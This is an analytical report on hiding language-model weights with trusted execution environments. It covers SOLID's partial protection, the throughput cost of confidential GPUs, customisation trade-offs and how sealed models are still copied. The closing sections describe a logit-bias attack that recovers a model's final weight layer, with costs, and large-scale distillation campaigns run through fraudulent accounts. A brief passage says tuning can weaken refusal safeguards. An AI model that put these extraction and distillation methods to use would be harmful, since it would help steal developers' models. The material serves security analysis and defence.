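C(p) = the lowest cost of any attack that produces a copy scoring at least p

The attacker's budget should include computing time and, for a model on a customer's premises, the number of queries. C(p), the budget needed to reach a score of p, can distinguish two schemes that both leave the copy no better than random guessing at a fixed budget. The distillation ratio would be about the same for both, because it reports only the score at that budget.

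Every scheme has a ceiling on this measure, because an attacker with enough money can train an equivalent model from scratch or distil one from the original's logits. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that the two costs are of about the same order of magnitude. Full protection should come close to that ceiling if the TEE is secure. Nobody has measured how far below it SOLID falls.

Researchers could test SOLID's claim to match full protection by giving two attackers the same public model and the same queries, but letting only one use the readable layers. They would increase each attacker's budget until its copy recovered, say, 80% of the original's performance above chance, and then compare what the attackers spent. If both spent about the same, the claim would be justified. If the one with the readable layers spent a hundredth as much, the claim would be wrong, although SOLID might still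 be good enough for a model that few people would spend much to steal.

The second result seems more likely, because the attacker would have more than 97% of the model. The experiment would be expensive on a model with 70 billion weights but quite feasible on one with seven billion. It should include at least one model not derived from a public one, because that is where SOLID is most likely to work and where a frontier developer has the most to lose.

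## What each option costs to serve

In 2018, a neural network sealed in a processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) ran about 50 times slower than on an ordinary GPU, so hiding only part of a model looked like the practical choice. GPU confidential computing has since made full protection much faster. In tests published in 2026, sealing a whole language model cut its throughput (tokens a server produces per second) by about 1% to 39%, depending mostly on the software and the workload. Several partial schemes add more overhead than that.

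### Where the 50-fold figure comes from

In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) ran image classifiers inside SGX, an early Intel TEE, on a desktop processor. The TEE processed 16 images a second with MobileNet, a small classifier. An unprotected NVIDIA graphics card processed 900, or 56 times as many.

They give three reasons for such gaps. SGX protected only 128 megabytes of memory, so the processor had to keep moving the pieces of a larger model in and out. Running several threads at once barely helped, so they used only one. And SGX existed only on desktop processors, which, with or without a TEE, are much slower than a GPU at the multiplications in a neural network.

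Most of the 50-fold gap in the MobileNet result was probably the ordinary difference between a single processor thread and a GPU. The memory limit can't explain it, because MobileNet's 4.2 million weights take up about 17 megabytes at four bytes each and should have fitted easily.

*SpliTEE* (2026) measures the two effects separately for language models on a modern server. The processor was 13 times slower than the GPU when unprotected and 14 times slower than the GPU with TDX, Intel's current TEE. The TEE therefore added less than a tenth to the processor's running time, and the rest of the slowdown came from not using the GPU.

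Tramèr and Boneh addressed this by keeping the non-linear steps in the TEE and sending the multiplications to the GPU, using the masking that TEESlice later adopted. This ran 4 to 11 times faster than doing everything in the TEE, but several times slower than an unprotected GPU. It left the weights readable because they wanted to protect users' data and check the GPU's results, not to hide the model from the machine's owner. Later researchers adapted the method to hide weights.

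### Bringing the GPU inside the TEE

With GPU confidential computing, a sealed model runs on the same chip as an unsealed one. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a large matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300, a recent data-centre GPU, ran at 99.8% of its unprotected speed.

Computation has little overhead because the GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory, so it has nothing to decrypt as it works. The overhead comes from moving data or commands between the processor and the GPU, or between GPUs, because the hardware encrypts that traffic.

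### Tests on B200 GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran each test with confidential computing on and off, using the same server with eight B200 GPUs, the same disks and the same model files, and changing nothing else. Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, answering 32 requests at a time with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Confidential computing lowered throughput by 1.5% on four GPUs and by about 3% on eight. These figures are based on medians of five runs in each mode. They are more reliable than the other results for this model, most of which come from single runs that can vary by about two percentage points.

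Those results depend on well-configured software. With the standard release of SGLang, a popular program for serving language models, the small model Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on a single B200. Asad and Grunseid then applied patches, the most important of which copies finished tokens out of the GPU in the background. With the patches, the loss was within 1% at every load they tried. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

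They present this as the removal of the same penalty, but the patched test used a model with 72 billion weights. A larger model takes longer to produce each token, so a fixed delay slows it by a smaller percentage. Better evidence comes from another single-GPU test, in which the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed. The patches had not yet become standard in the main serving programs, so a customer who installs one of these programs unmodified should expect the larger loss.

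The loss of throughput also depends on the length of the answers. In single runs on eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers but only 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. A hospital that uses a model to assign short codes to patient records would therefore lose a larger share of its throughput than one that uses it to draft long letters.

Protection slows training more than it slows well-tuned serving. On eight GPUs, each training step took 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model and 13% longer for a conventional one. With 8-bit numbers, which normally speed up training, the conventional model's steps took 24% longer.

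Asad and Grunseid's employer benefits if customers think the overhead is small, but the two researchers use a good paired design and publish their bad results as well as their good ones. The 1% to 3% range is best read as the overhead an expert can achieve on a suitable workload.

### Tests on other GPUs

Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Mozilla and have less of a commercial stake in the answer, measured the slowdown in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). They rented a machine with one H100, an older GPU, from Google Cloud. Confidential computing reduced throughput from 1,458.65 to 1,239.26 tokens a second for Mistral-7B, and from 993.80 to 820.31 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

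They describe these as drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided each difference by the confidential figure, which gives the extra capacity an operator would need to make up the loss. The drops themselves are 15.0% and 17.5%:

(1,458.65 − 1,239.26) / 1,458.65 = 15.0%

(1,458.65 − 1,239.26) / 1,239.26 = 17.7%

The percentage of throughput lost and the percentage of extra capacity needed to replace it are nearly equal for small losses but diverge for large ones. A server that loses half its throughput needs 100% more capacity.

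The Mozilla test sent Mistral-7B ten requests a second. In a separate test, the unprotected server completed at most about 1.5 a second, so it was probably overloaded at ten, which makes the result a fair measure of full capacity. Wang and colleagues also found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, but kept rising up to 40 without protection. An operator who tested a model in confidential mode only under light load would therefore overestimate what it could handle. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity. Their test machine had Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off, so they measured speed on a configuration a careful developer might not accept.

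*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports larger overheads on one H200 running Llama-3.1-8B. Throughput overhead was 62.8% when the server handled one request at a time and 35.0% when it handled 64. In the same tests, the time between tokens rose by 73.9% and 35.2%. These increases fit the throughput figures only if those figures also measure the extra capacity needed to make up for the slowdown, in which case throughput would have fallen by about 39% and 26%. Attestation took about 1.2 seconds, but a server does it at start-up, so it adds almost nothing to the overhead of a long-running service.

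On the B300, Yin and Wang measured losses from 1.1% to 27.6%. The lowest figure comes from a test that sent only 1.19 requests a second, so the server had time to absorb the delays and the result shows very little about capacity. When they kept the GPU busy, conventional models lost 13% to 14% and mixture-of-experts models lost 25% to 28%. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, another confidential-computing company, ran each test only once, on hardware they had for a limited time. Still, the losses on a busy GPU are much larger than the 1% to 3% from the B200 tests.

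### Commands, copies and links between GPUs

To produce one token, the processor may send the GPU well over a hundred separate commands. Asad and Grunseid found that each took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the hardware encrypts the channel that carries them. They used this to explain the slowdown in a test of vLLM, another serving program, which issued about 185 commands per step:

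185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. When the server handles more requests at once, each step involves more computation but about the same number of commands, so the percentage loss falls. Software can also reduce the loss by recording a sequence of commands and submitting it as one. In a simplified model of text generation, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

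Confidential mode also slows copies between the processor and the GPU. On the B300, the speed of a sustained copy fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second, and copies that would normally run side by side had to queue. To save time, serving programs usually copy out the last token while preparing the next step. In confidential mode the copies can't overlap, but the program still spends time setting up the overlap.

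Yin and Wang turned that optimisation off by changing one setting. This raised throughput for a protected 27-billion-weight model from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. The same model reached 4,522 without protection, so the change recovered 57% of the loss.

The two teams disagree about what slows vLLM down. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to the commands, while Yin and Wang traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost in their test to 1,138 small copies. They used different models, GPUs and versions of vLLM, so both may be right about their own set-ups. Yin and Wang's evidence is more direct, because they timed the individual operations in the running program. Either way, operators can recover much of the loss by changing the software.

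The overhead from links between GPUs is harder to reduce. A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange results as they work through the layers. In the B200 tests, encrypting that traffic reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made short messages about four times slower. The operator can reduce the traffic by using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model. On four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 kept 94% of its eight-GPU throughput, and its performance penalty from encryption was about half as large. The overhead is higher in training than in serving because GPUs spend more of their time exchanging results.

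The percentage overhead is larger on faster GPUs, because they shorten the computation but not the encrypted copying. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The overhead could therefore grow with each new generation of chips until hardware makers speed up the encrypted copying. A standard called TDISP would let a GPU exchange data directly with the processor's protected memory, but the systems in these tests did not support it.

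### What partial schemes cost

With partial protection, data must cross the TEE boundary for every token. SOLID needs one large crossing per token, after the hidden first layers. For Llama2-7B, that crossing carries only 4,096 numbers, or about eight kilobytes at two bytes each.

Running the hidden layers on a processor causes the larger delay. If the processor's TEE takes 14 times as long as the GPU, as in *SpliTEE*, then hiding one of Llama2-7B's 32 layers adds about 13/32, or 41%, to the time per token. Hiding two of Llama2-70B's 80 layers adds about 33%. These estimates are rough because the ratio comes from different models. The GPU could serve other customers while the processor works, so total throughput might fall much less, but each user would still wait longer than with a well-tuned sealed model.

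Other schemes move data between the TEE and the GPU in every layer. SecureInfer, which protects selected components throughout the model, took 2.06 times as long as running the model on an unprotected GPU, but was 4.7 times faster than running everything in the TEE. Nayan and colleagues found that moving one block of data from the GPU to the processor took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds.

These delays add up quickly. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; the lead author is not the Huang behind SOLID) describes Talaria, a scheme that hides a customer's prompts from a cloud provider. The TEE sends masked data to the GPU for every multiplication by the model's weights. Even if it combines multiplications that share an input, it needs about four round trips per layer, or 320 per token for an 80-layer model. At 0.2 milliseconds per round trip, the transfers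 alone would take 64 milliseconds per token, which limits a single user to about 15 tokens a second.

A developer can avoid most of this traffic by keeping the whole model on the GPU in disguised form, as *Amulet* (2025) proposes. The TEE then handles only the input and the final result. The disguise slows the GPU's own work, and in tests the protected model took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as an unprotected one.

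Masking also uses memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* compares fresh masks, which resist the attack on reused noise described above, with stored masks, which do not. To calculate the effect of a fresh mask, the TEE has to load a 224-megabyte table of weights for each layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Ten stored masks and their effects take up only 0.7 megabytes per layer. With eight requests at once, the server produced 0.5 tokens a second with fresh masks and 18.6 with stored ones.

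The TEE could prepare fresh masks ahead of time and use each one once, as Tramèr and Boneh suggest. For the same Llama model, the stored results would take up about half a megabyte per token, counting only one table of weights in each layer. The TEE would also do the same amount of work as before, but earlier. This suits a service with quiet periods, but a busy service would use up masks faster than it could make them.

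On a GPU that supports confidential computing, sealing the whole model is therefore usually both faster and more protective than sealing part of it. Partial schemes are still faster on phones and on GPUs without a confidential mode, where sealing the whole model means running all of it on the CPU. A developer with a suitable GPU needs a reason other than speed to leave layers readable, such as letting customers retrain them.

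### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a chip. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, used it to generate text with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. On one H100, each token took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before their optimisations. Processing the prompt took another 4,630 seconds, so a 100-token answer would take more than 16 hours.

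Their system hides the prompt from a server that can read the weights. To hide the weights from a customer, a developer would have to encrypt them too, which would probably be even slower. The developer would also have to keep the key and decrypt every answer, so it would see the text that the hospital wanted to keep in-house.

Multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own, is faster but still far from practical. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B.

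### The extra GPUs for a 1,000-GPU service

Suppose a service needs 1,000 unprotected GPUs to meet demand. If protection lowers each GPU's throughput by a fraction d, the number of extra GPUs is

1,000 × d / (1 − d)

For a 3% drop, this gives 1,000 × 0.03 / 0.97, or about 31. For a 39% drop it gives about 640.

The table applies the formula to each measurement. Each result compares protected and unprotected runs of the same model, but the hardware, models and workloads differ between sources, so small differences between results mean little.

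| Option | Measured by | Hardware | Cost compared with an unprotected GPU | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, tuned software, long answers | Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | 1.5–3% less throughput | 15–31 |
| Whole model, tuned software, short answers | Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 14.4% less throughput | 168 |
| Whole model, stock software | Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 34–39% less throughput | 520–640 |
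| Whole model | Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 15.0–17.5% less throughput | 177–211 |
| Whole model | Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | 26–39% less throughput | 350–628 |
| Whole model, busy server | Yin and Wang | B300 | 13–28% less throughput | 150–380 |
| Whole model in a processor's TEE | *SpliTEE* | Server processor | 14 times slower | Uses no GPU |
| Selected components in the TEE | Nayan and colleagues | GPU and SGX processor | 2.06 times slower | Up to 1,060 |
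| Disguised weights on the GPU | *Amulet* | GPU | 2.8–4.8 times slower | 1,800–3,800 |
| Homomorphic encryption | Kanpak and Unat | 1 H100 | 544 seconds per token | Impractical |

The figures for partial schemes are less certain because those tests measured response time, not the capacity of a busy server. SecureInfer's GPU spends part of that time waiting for the TEE, so an operator might need fewer extra GPUs but more processors.

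The extra GPUs also use electricity. In Asad and Grunseid's worst test with stock software, the GPU drew less power in confidential mode (543 watts, versus 687 without it) because it spent more time idle. But it also produced 39% fewer tokens, so each token took about 29% more energy. At those rates, the 1,000 unprotected GPUs would draw 687 kilowatts, and the roughly 1,640 confidential GPUs needed to match their output would draw about 890. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential computing doesn't increase energy use, but they measured power, which is energy per second, rather than energy per token.

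A hospital with a single server may not need extra GPUs, since the server is probably idle much of the time. But staff might notice slower answers, depending on the set-up. In the H200 tests, each token took 74% longer to appear when the server handled one request at a time. On eight B200s with well-configured software, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss of throughput at that load.

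## How much customisation each option allows

Where the GPU has a confidential mode, customisation is a better reason than speed to leave some layers readable. Huang and colleagues found that customers who could train all but the first two layers of Llama2-70B got most of the benefit of training the whole model. But they compared this with a sealed model that nobody had tuned. A developer could let customers tune a sealed model without showing them its weights, so the comparison overstates how much full protection has to limit customisation.

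### What customers can do with readable weights

A customer who has all the weights can train them in any way, including full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes full fine-tuning as having the highest potential quality, while LoRA costs less and needs less data. The usual method of full fine-tuning stores about 16 bytes per weight during training, so a model with 70 billion weights needs more than a terabyte of memory.

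With LoRA, which TEESlice also uses, the output of a table of weights becomes

h = Wx + BAx

where x is the input, W is the original table, and A and B are the adapter's two thin tables. At the size Huang and colleagues chose for Llama2-70B, a table of 67 million weights gets an adapter of about 1.6 million.

Adapters also let one model do several jobs. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital server on which one base model, with a separate adapter for each job, directs patients to the right department, carries out first assessments, helps doctors analyse cases and writes records. A server with a single adapter can add BA to W in advance, but a server with several has to calculate BAx separately. In tests with very short answers, the separate calculation reduced throughput by 45% on average, or 24% with faster software.

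Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to give the better one. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends it for preferences that are hard to define. A hospital could use it to teach a model how its doctors like their letters written.

Some companies customise models much more extensively. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters began by tuning commercial models with LoRA, which improved them at the target tasks but made them worse at others. The company now takes an open-weight model, continues its pre-training on company data and then trains it in several more stages. Few developers would offer that much control over a model they wanted to keep secret.

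A customer cannot change the weights in hidden layers or attach adapters there. The position of the hidden layers also matters, because training works backwards from the error in the model's output. If the developer hides the first layers, the customer can work back through every readable layer and stop at the boundary. If the developer hides the last layers, the error must first pass back through them, so the TEE has to do that part of the calculation and send out the result. This requires extra software and gives an attacker more information about the hidden weights.

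### SOLID's results on Llama2-70B

Huang and colleagues tuned Llama2-70B separately for six domains, with 62,000 to 262,000 training examples for each. Higher scores are better, and the conversation score is out of 10.

| Domain | Fully secured | SAP-DP | SOLID | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 53.15 | 61.10 | 62.40 | 64.06 |
| Code | 24.90 | 36.87 | 43.99 | 44.58 |
| Medicine | 53.68 | 54.55 | 62.73 | 63.40 |
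| Law | 79.63 | 83.40 | 93.85 | 94.17 |
| Finance | 55.63 | 65.78 | 87.51 | 88.22 |
| Conversation | 7.19 | 7.41 | 7.46 | 7.42 |

The most useful comparison is the share of the fully open model's improvement that each scheme keeps. For SOLID in maths, this is

(62.40 − 53.15) / (64.06 − 53.15) = 85%

SOLID keeps 98% of the improvement in law and finance. SAP-DP, which leaves only six of the 80 layers readable, keeps 73% of it in maths, 26% in law and 31% in finance. Hiding the last two layers allows about as much customisation as hiding the first two, with scores of 62.53 in maths and 93.91 in law. The choice therefore depends on security, and hiding the first layers was far more secure in Huang and colleagues' tests.

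Huang and colleagues report two finance scores for the fully secured model, 55.63 in one table and 37.54 in another, and don't explain the difference. SOLID scores 87.51 in both tables, so its advantage over full protection is either 32 or 50 points. SOLID keeps at least 98% of the improvement with either figure.

The SOLID paper describes its results for fully open models as full-parameter fine-tuning, but the researchers tuned Llama2-70B with LoRA adapters on a version compressed to four bits per weight. The results therefore show that a customer who uses adapters loses little performance under SOLID. The researchers did train every weight of the two small Phi models, but tuning hardly helped these. Phi-2's law score rose from 56.46 to 57.19 when fully open and to 57.11 with SOLID, so hiding layers could not have reduced the improvement by much.

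Some of the largest gains probably overstate what tuning adds. The law and finance prompts contained no worked examples, while the maths prompts had eight and the medical prompts had five. On Llama2-7B, tuning the open model added 39 points in law and 45 in finance, but only 9 in maths and 11 in medicine. Part of the difference may come from the model learning the answer format, which a customer could also teach by putting examples in the prompt. The law training data also came from LegalBench, the same collection as the law test, so the model was trained on questions very similar to those in the test.

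### How quickly the benefit disappears

Hiding more layers can remove the benefit of tuning. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of hidden layers in Llama2-7B from one to five, its maths score after tuning fell from 29% to 21%. The untuned model scores 20.24%, so hiding five of the 32 layers removed nearly all the improvement from tuning. A developer who hides a few extra layers as a precaution could lose the ability to customise the model effectively, which is the main reason for choosing partial protection.

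This result is hard to reconcile with SAP-DP's result on Llama2-70B, where training only six layers kept 73% of the maths improvement. The models differ in size and training settings, and SAP-DP hides the opposite end of the layer stack. Even so, it would be surprising if training six layers of one model helped a customer far more than training 27 of another. Huang and colleagues tuned Llama2-7B with only one random seed, so the experiment needs repeating before the fall can be treated as a general rule.

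SAP-DP's results on Llama2-7B are also questionable, because in five of the six domains they match the fully secured model's scores to two decimal places. Training six layers would almost certainly have changed at least some of the scores, so either the tuning had no effect or somebody copied the numbers. The comparison on Mistral-7B looks more reliable. That model's maths score was 38.21 when fully secured, 41.47 with SAP-DP and 46.10 with SOLID. The original SAP, which doesn't add noise to the logits, might allow better customisation.

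### The baseline assumes no tuning

The fully secured Llama2-70B scores 53.15 in maths, the same as the untuned model. Its code score of 24.90 is the average of the untuned model's scores on two programming tests, 24.80 and 25.00. Huang and colleagues evidently treated a fully secured model as one the customer can't tune at all.

Customers can't tune a sealed model if its software only answers questions, but the developer can choose to offer tuning too. Although customers can't read the hidden weights, a program inside the TEE can still change them or add an adapter.

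The hospital could encrypt its records and send them to the TEE. Software there would decrypt them, train an adapter on all 80 layers and use it to answer the hospital's questions. Attestation would let both sides check this software. The developer would want to know that the software can't export the weights, and the hospital that it can't send out patient records.

A TEE doesn't change the arithmetic of training, so an adapter trained this way should score about the same as the fully open model. That would be about 64 in maths, slightly better than SOLID's 62.40. No one seems to have published a test of this on a sealed language model, but the B200 tests showed that the hardware can already handle the training, with steps taking 11% to 24% longer.

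The customer would still have less freedom than with readable weights. They could use only the training methods the developer had built in, and they couldn't examine the layers to find out why a tuned model had gone wrong. The adapter should also stay encrypted outside the TEE. It could contain details from the hospital's records, and it might reveal something about the hidden layers, because training works back through them to produce it. For a customer who just wants a model trained on its procedures, these limits probably matter less than the extra security.

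### Adapting a sealed model from outside

Customers can also adapt a sealed model without changing its weights, most simply by putting instructions and examples in the prompt. Google Cloud recommends tuning when a customer has more examples than a prompt can handle, or wants to avoid paying to process the same long instructions with every request.

Retrieval adds information the model never learned. A program searches the customer's documents and puts relevant passages in the prompt. This works well for looking up a hospital's policy on visiting hours but less well for teaching the model an unfamiliar skill. Lorica describes C3 AI, a software company whose internal programming system doesn't appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Giving frontier models tools and letting them work in several steps raised this to about 60%, but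 each response took roughly two minutes, which may be acceptable for writing software but not for a doctor seeing a patient.

A customer could also train a small open-weight model and use it to steer the sealed one. In a method known as proxy tuning, the program calculates

adjusted logits = sealed model's logits + (tuned small model's logits − untuned small model's logits)

The part in brackets measures how tuning changed the small model's scores for each possible next token, and the program applies the same change to the large model's scores. The models must use the same set of tokens. The program also needs the sealed model's logits, which would also help someone trying to copy that model. The developer could avoid releasing the logits by running the small models inside the TEE.

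Huang and colleagues' fully secured baseline includes none of these methods, apart from the worked examples in some test prompts. A fair test would give customers of the sealed model the best available prompts, retrieval and in-TEE adapters, then measure how much SOLID adds.

### What developers allow in late 2026

Customers who can upload their data can also tune a closed model through its developer's interface, though this option has narrowed considerably for the leading models.

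OpenAI's interface offers supervised training on example answers, preference training and reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that, for the last of these, the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores answers. The system generates several answers to each prompt, scores them and trains the model towards those that score higher.

OpenAI is now closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July the company excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model, which may be soon. For example, reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

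Google is moving in the other direction, though slowly. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of supervised tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. By then Google had already released three Gemini 4 models that month, and its announcements of them list many features but not tuning. Such a delay can leave customers without a replacement for a tuned model. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer's post on Google's developer forum, describes a service that ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down in June 2026. The customer had no newer Gemini model to tune.

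Anthropic's models have been harder still to tune. In 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* described Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude. Two years later, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could tune it in only one region. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives 10 March 2026 as the date the model became "Legacy" on Bedrock, which ended new tuning jobs, and 10 September as its retirement date. Unless AWS has since added another, customers can no longer tune any Claude model on Bedrock.

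Amazon lets customers tune several of its own Nova models. It added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock in December 2025, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) reports average accuracy gains of 66% over untuned models. That is a seller's figure and is unlikely to predict the gain for any particular hospital.

A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but these standard ones make Huang and colleagues' baseline more realistic than it first appears. Customers who use the most capable closed models through the standard services often can't tune them, even though tuning is possible while the weights stay hidden.

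Lack of demand may not be why developers have stopped. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) argues that the market for custom models was small because nobody offered a good enough way to make them. The company sells such a service, which gives it a reason to hold this view. Its customers bring their own data and write their own training procedure, while the company runs the infrastructure.

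All these services require the customer to send its training data to the provider's machines. Google runs tuning jobs for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the United States and the European Union, which may satisfy a rule that data must stay within a region, but not a rule that it must stay inside the hospital. A customer who is allowed to upload records should still check that the contract specifies which of the provider's staff can read them and how long the provider keeps them. Tuning inside a TEE on the customer's premises would avoid most of this problem.

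### Why a developer might limit tuning

Tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. When OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, VentureBeat cautioned that research had found tuned models may be more prone to jailbreaks and hallucinations. That could affect even customers who mean no harm, much as Thomson Reuters' tuning damaged abilities the company hadn't meant to change.

SOLID gives the developer little control over customisation, because the customer tunes the readable layers without oversight. Huang and colleagues call their conversation test "alignment", but it measures the quality of the model's answers. They don't report whether customised models still refuse dangerous requests.

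A developer who offers tuning inside a TEE could have the software test each new adapter on a set of dangerous requests and block any adapter that makes the model too compliant. These checks would work even on a disconnected machine and wouldn't reveal the hospital's records to the developer. A determined customer could keep adjusting the training data until an adapter passed, so the software should also limit the number of attempts.

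Some limits on tuning may therefore be deliberate, although OpenAI gave no reason in its published notice for closing its service. A developer can also make a less restricted version of its model and choose who gets it. Google does this with Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, which it offers only to customers it has approved for defensive security work.

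## How a fully secured model can still be copied

The fully secured model is the upper limit of security only if an attacker can learn little from its answers and the secure hardware never leaks, and both assumptions are too optimistic. Rival companies have trained models on millions of answers from systems whose weights they never saw, and anyone who owns a current secure processor can probably break its protections with cheap equipment.

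### Recovering the last layer from the logits

In 2024 researchers showed for the first time that outputs can reveal some of a commercial language model's actual weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the table that two OpenAI models used to turn their last vector into logits. That step is

z = W g(p)

where p is the prompt, g(p) is the vector of h numbers that leaves the last layer, W is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the largest of the original LLaMA models, W turns 8,192 numbers into 32,000 logits, so the logits must follow a pattern.

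In a toy model with three tokens, h = 1 and W = (1, 2, 3), a last vector of 2 gives the logits (2, 4, 6), and a last vector of 5 gives (5, 10, 15). Every answer is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so an observer can work out h and, except for its scale, W from a few answers.

In a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than h lists of logits and calculates how many are independent of one another, which gives h. The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h table. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits alone can't determine this table for a standard transformer.

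OpenAI's interface didn't return every logit. It returned log-probabilities (logits shifted so that the probabilities add up to one) for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. An attacker could use the bias to push any token into the top five and compare it with a reference token R:

z_i − z_R = (y_i − y_R) − B

Here y is the reported log-probability and B is the bias on token i. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary recovers the whole list, and the queries were cheap.

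| OpenAI model | Value of h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the test. It confirmed the sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, whose final layers they had not copied.

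Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently and published an estimate of h for gpt-3.5-turbo. For under $1,000, they measured h at between 4,600 and 4,650. They took the true value to be 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data can only raise the count. They also inferred that the model used about seven billion weights per token, but this estimate is much less certain because it assumes the model has typical proportions.

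A thief gains little from this attack. In a model the size of Llama2-7B, the final table has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the nonlinear layers beneath it. Still, the attack shows that an outsider can read some of a black-box model's weights.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. The attack costs about ten times as much if a customer can't combine the bias with log-probabilities in the same query. Finlayson and colleagues doubted that cost alone would hold attackers off for long. Once someone finds and publishes the pattern that a model's logits follow, everyone else needs only about h logits to work out a full list. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an h of 4,096, that is about 24 times fewer logits. Removing the bias option would stop the attack, since nobody knew how to recover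 full lists without it.

### Training on the answers

An attacker can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on the text of its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month. According to Lawfare, Google described one that used 100,000 queries to Gemini.

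By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes these exchanges to five companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
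| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying recorded conversations from resellers, and MiniMax of setting up a reselling service through a shell company to record the traffic. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, some of the counted exchanges were used to answer customers as well as to copy Claude.

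Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. At that rate, collecting the 51,000 examples used in Huang and colleagues' main attack on SOLID would have taken about 25 minutes.

Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They write that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

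There is good reason to believe that large-scale distillation happened. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the attacks to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Outsiders also can't check its counts.

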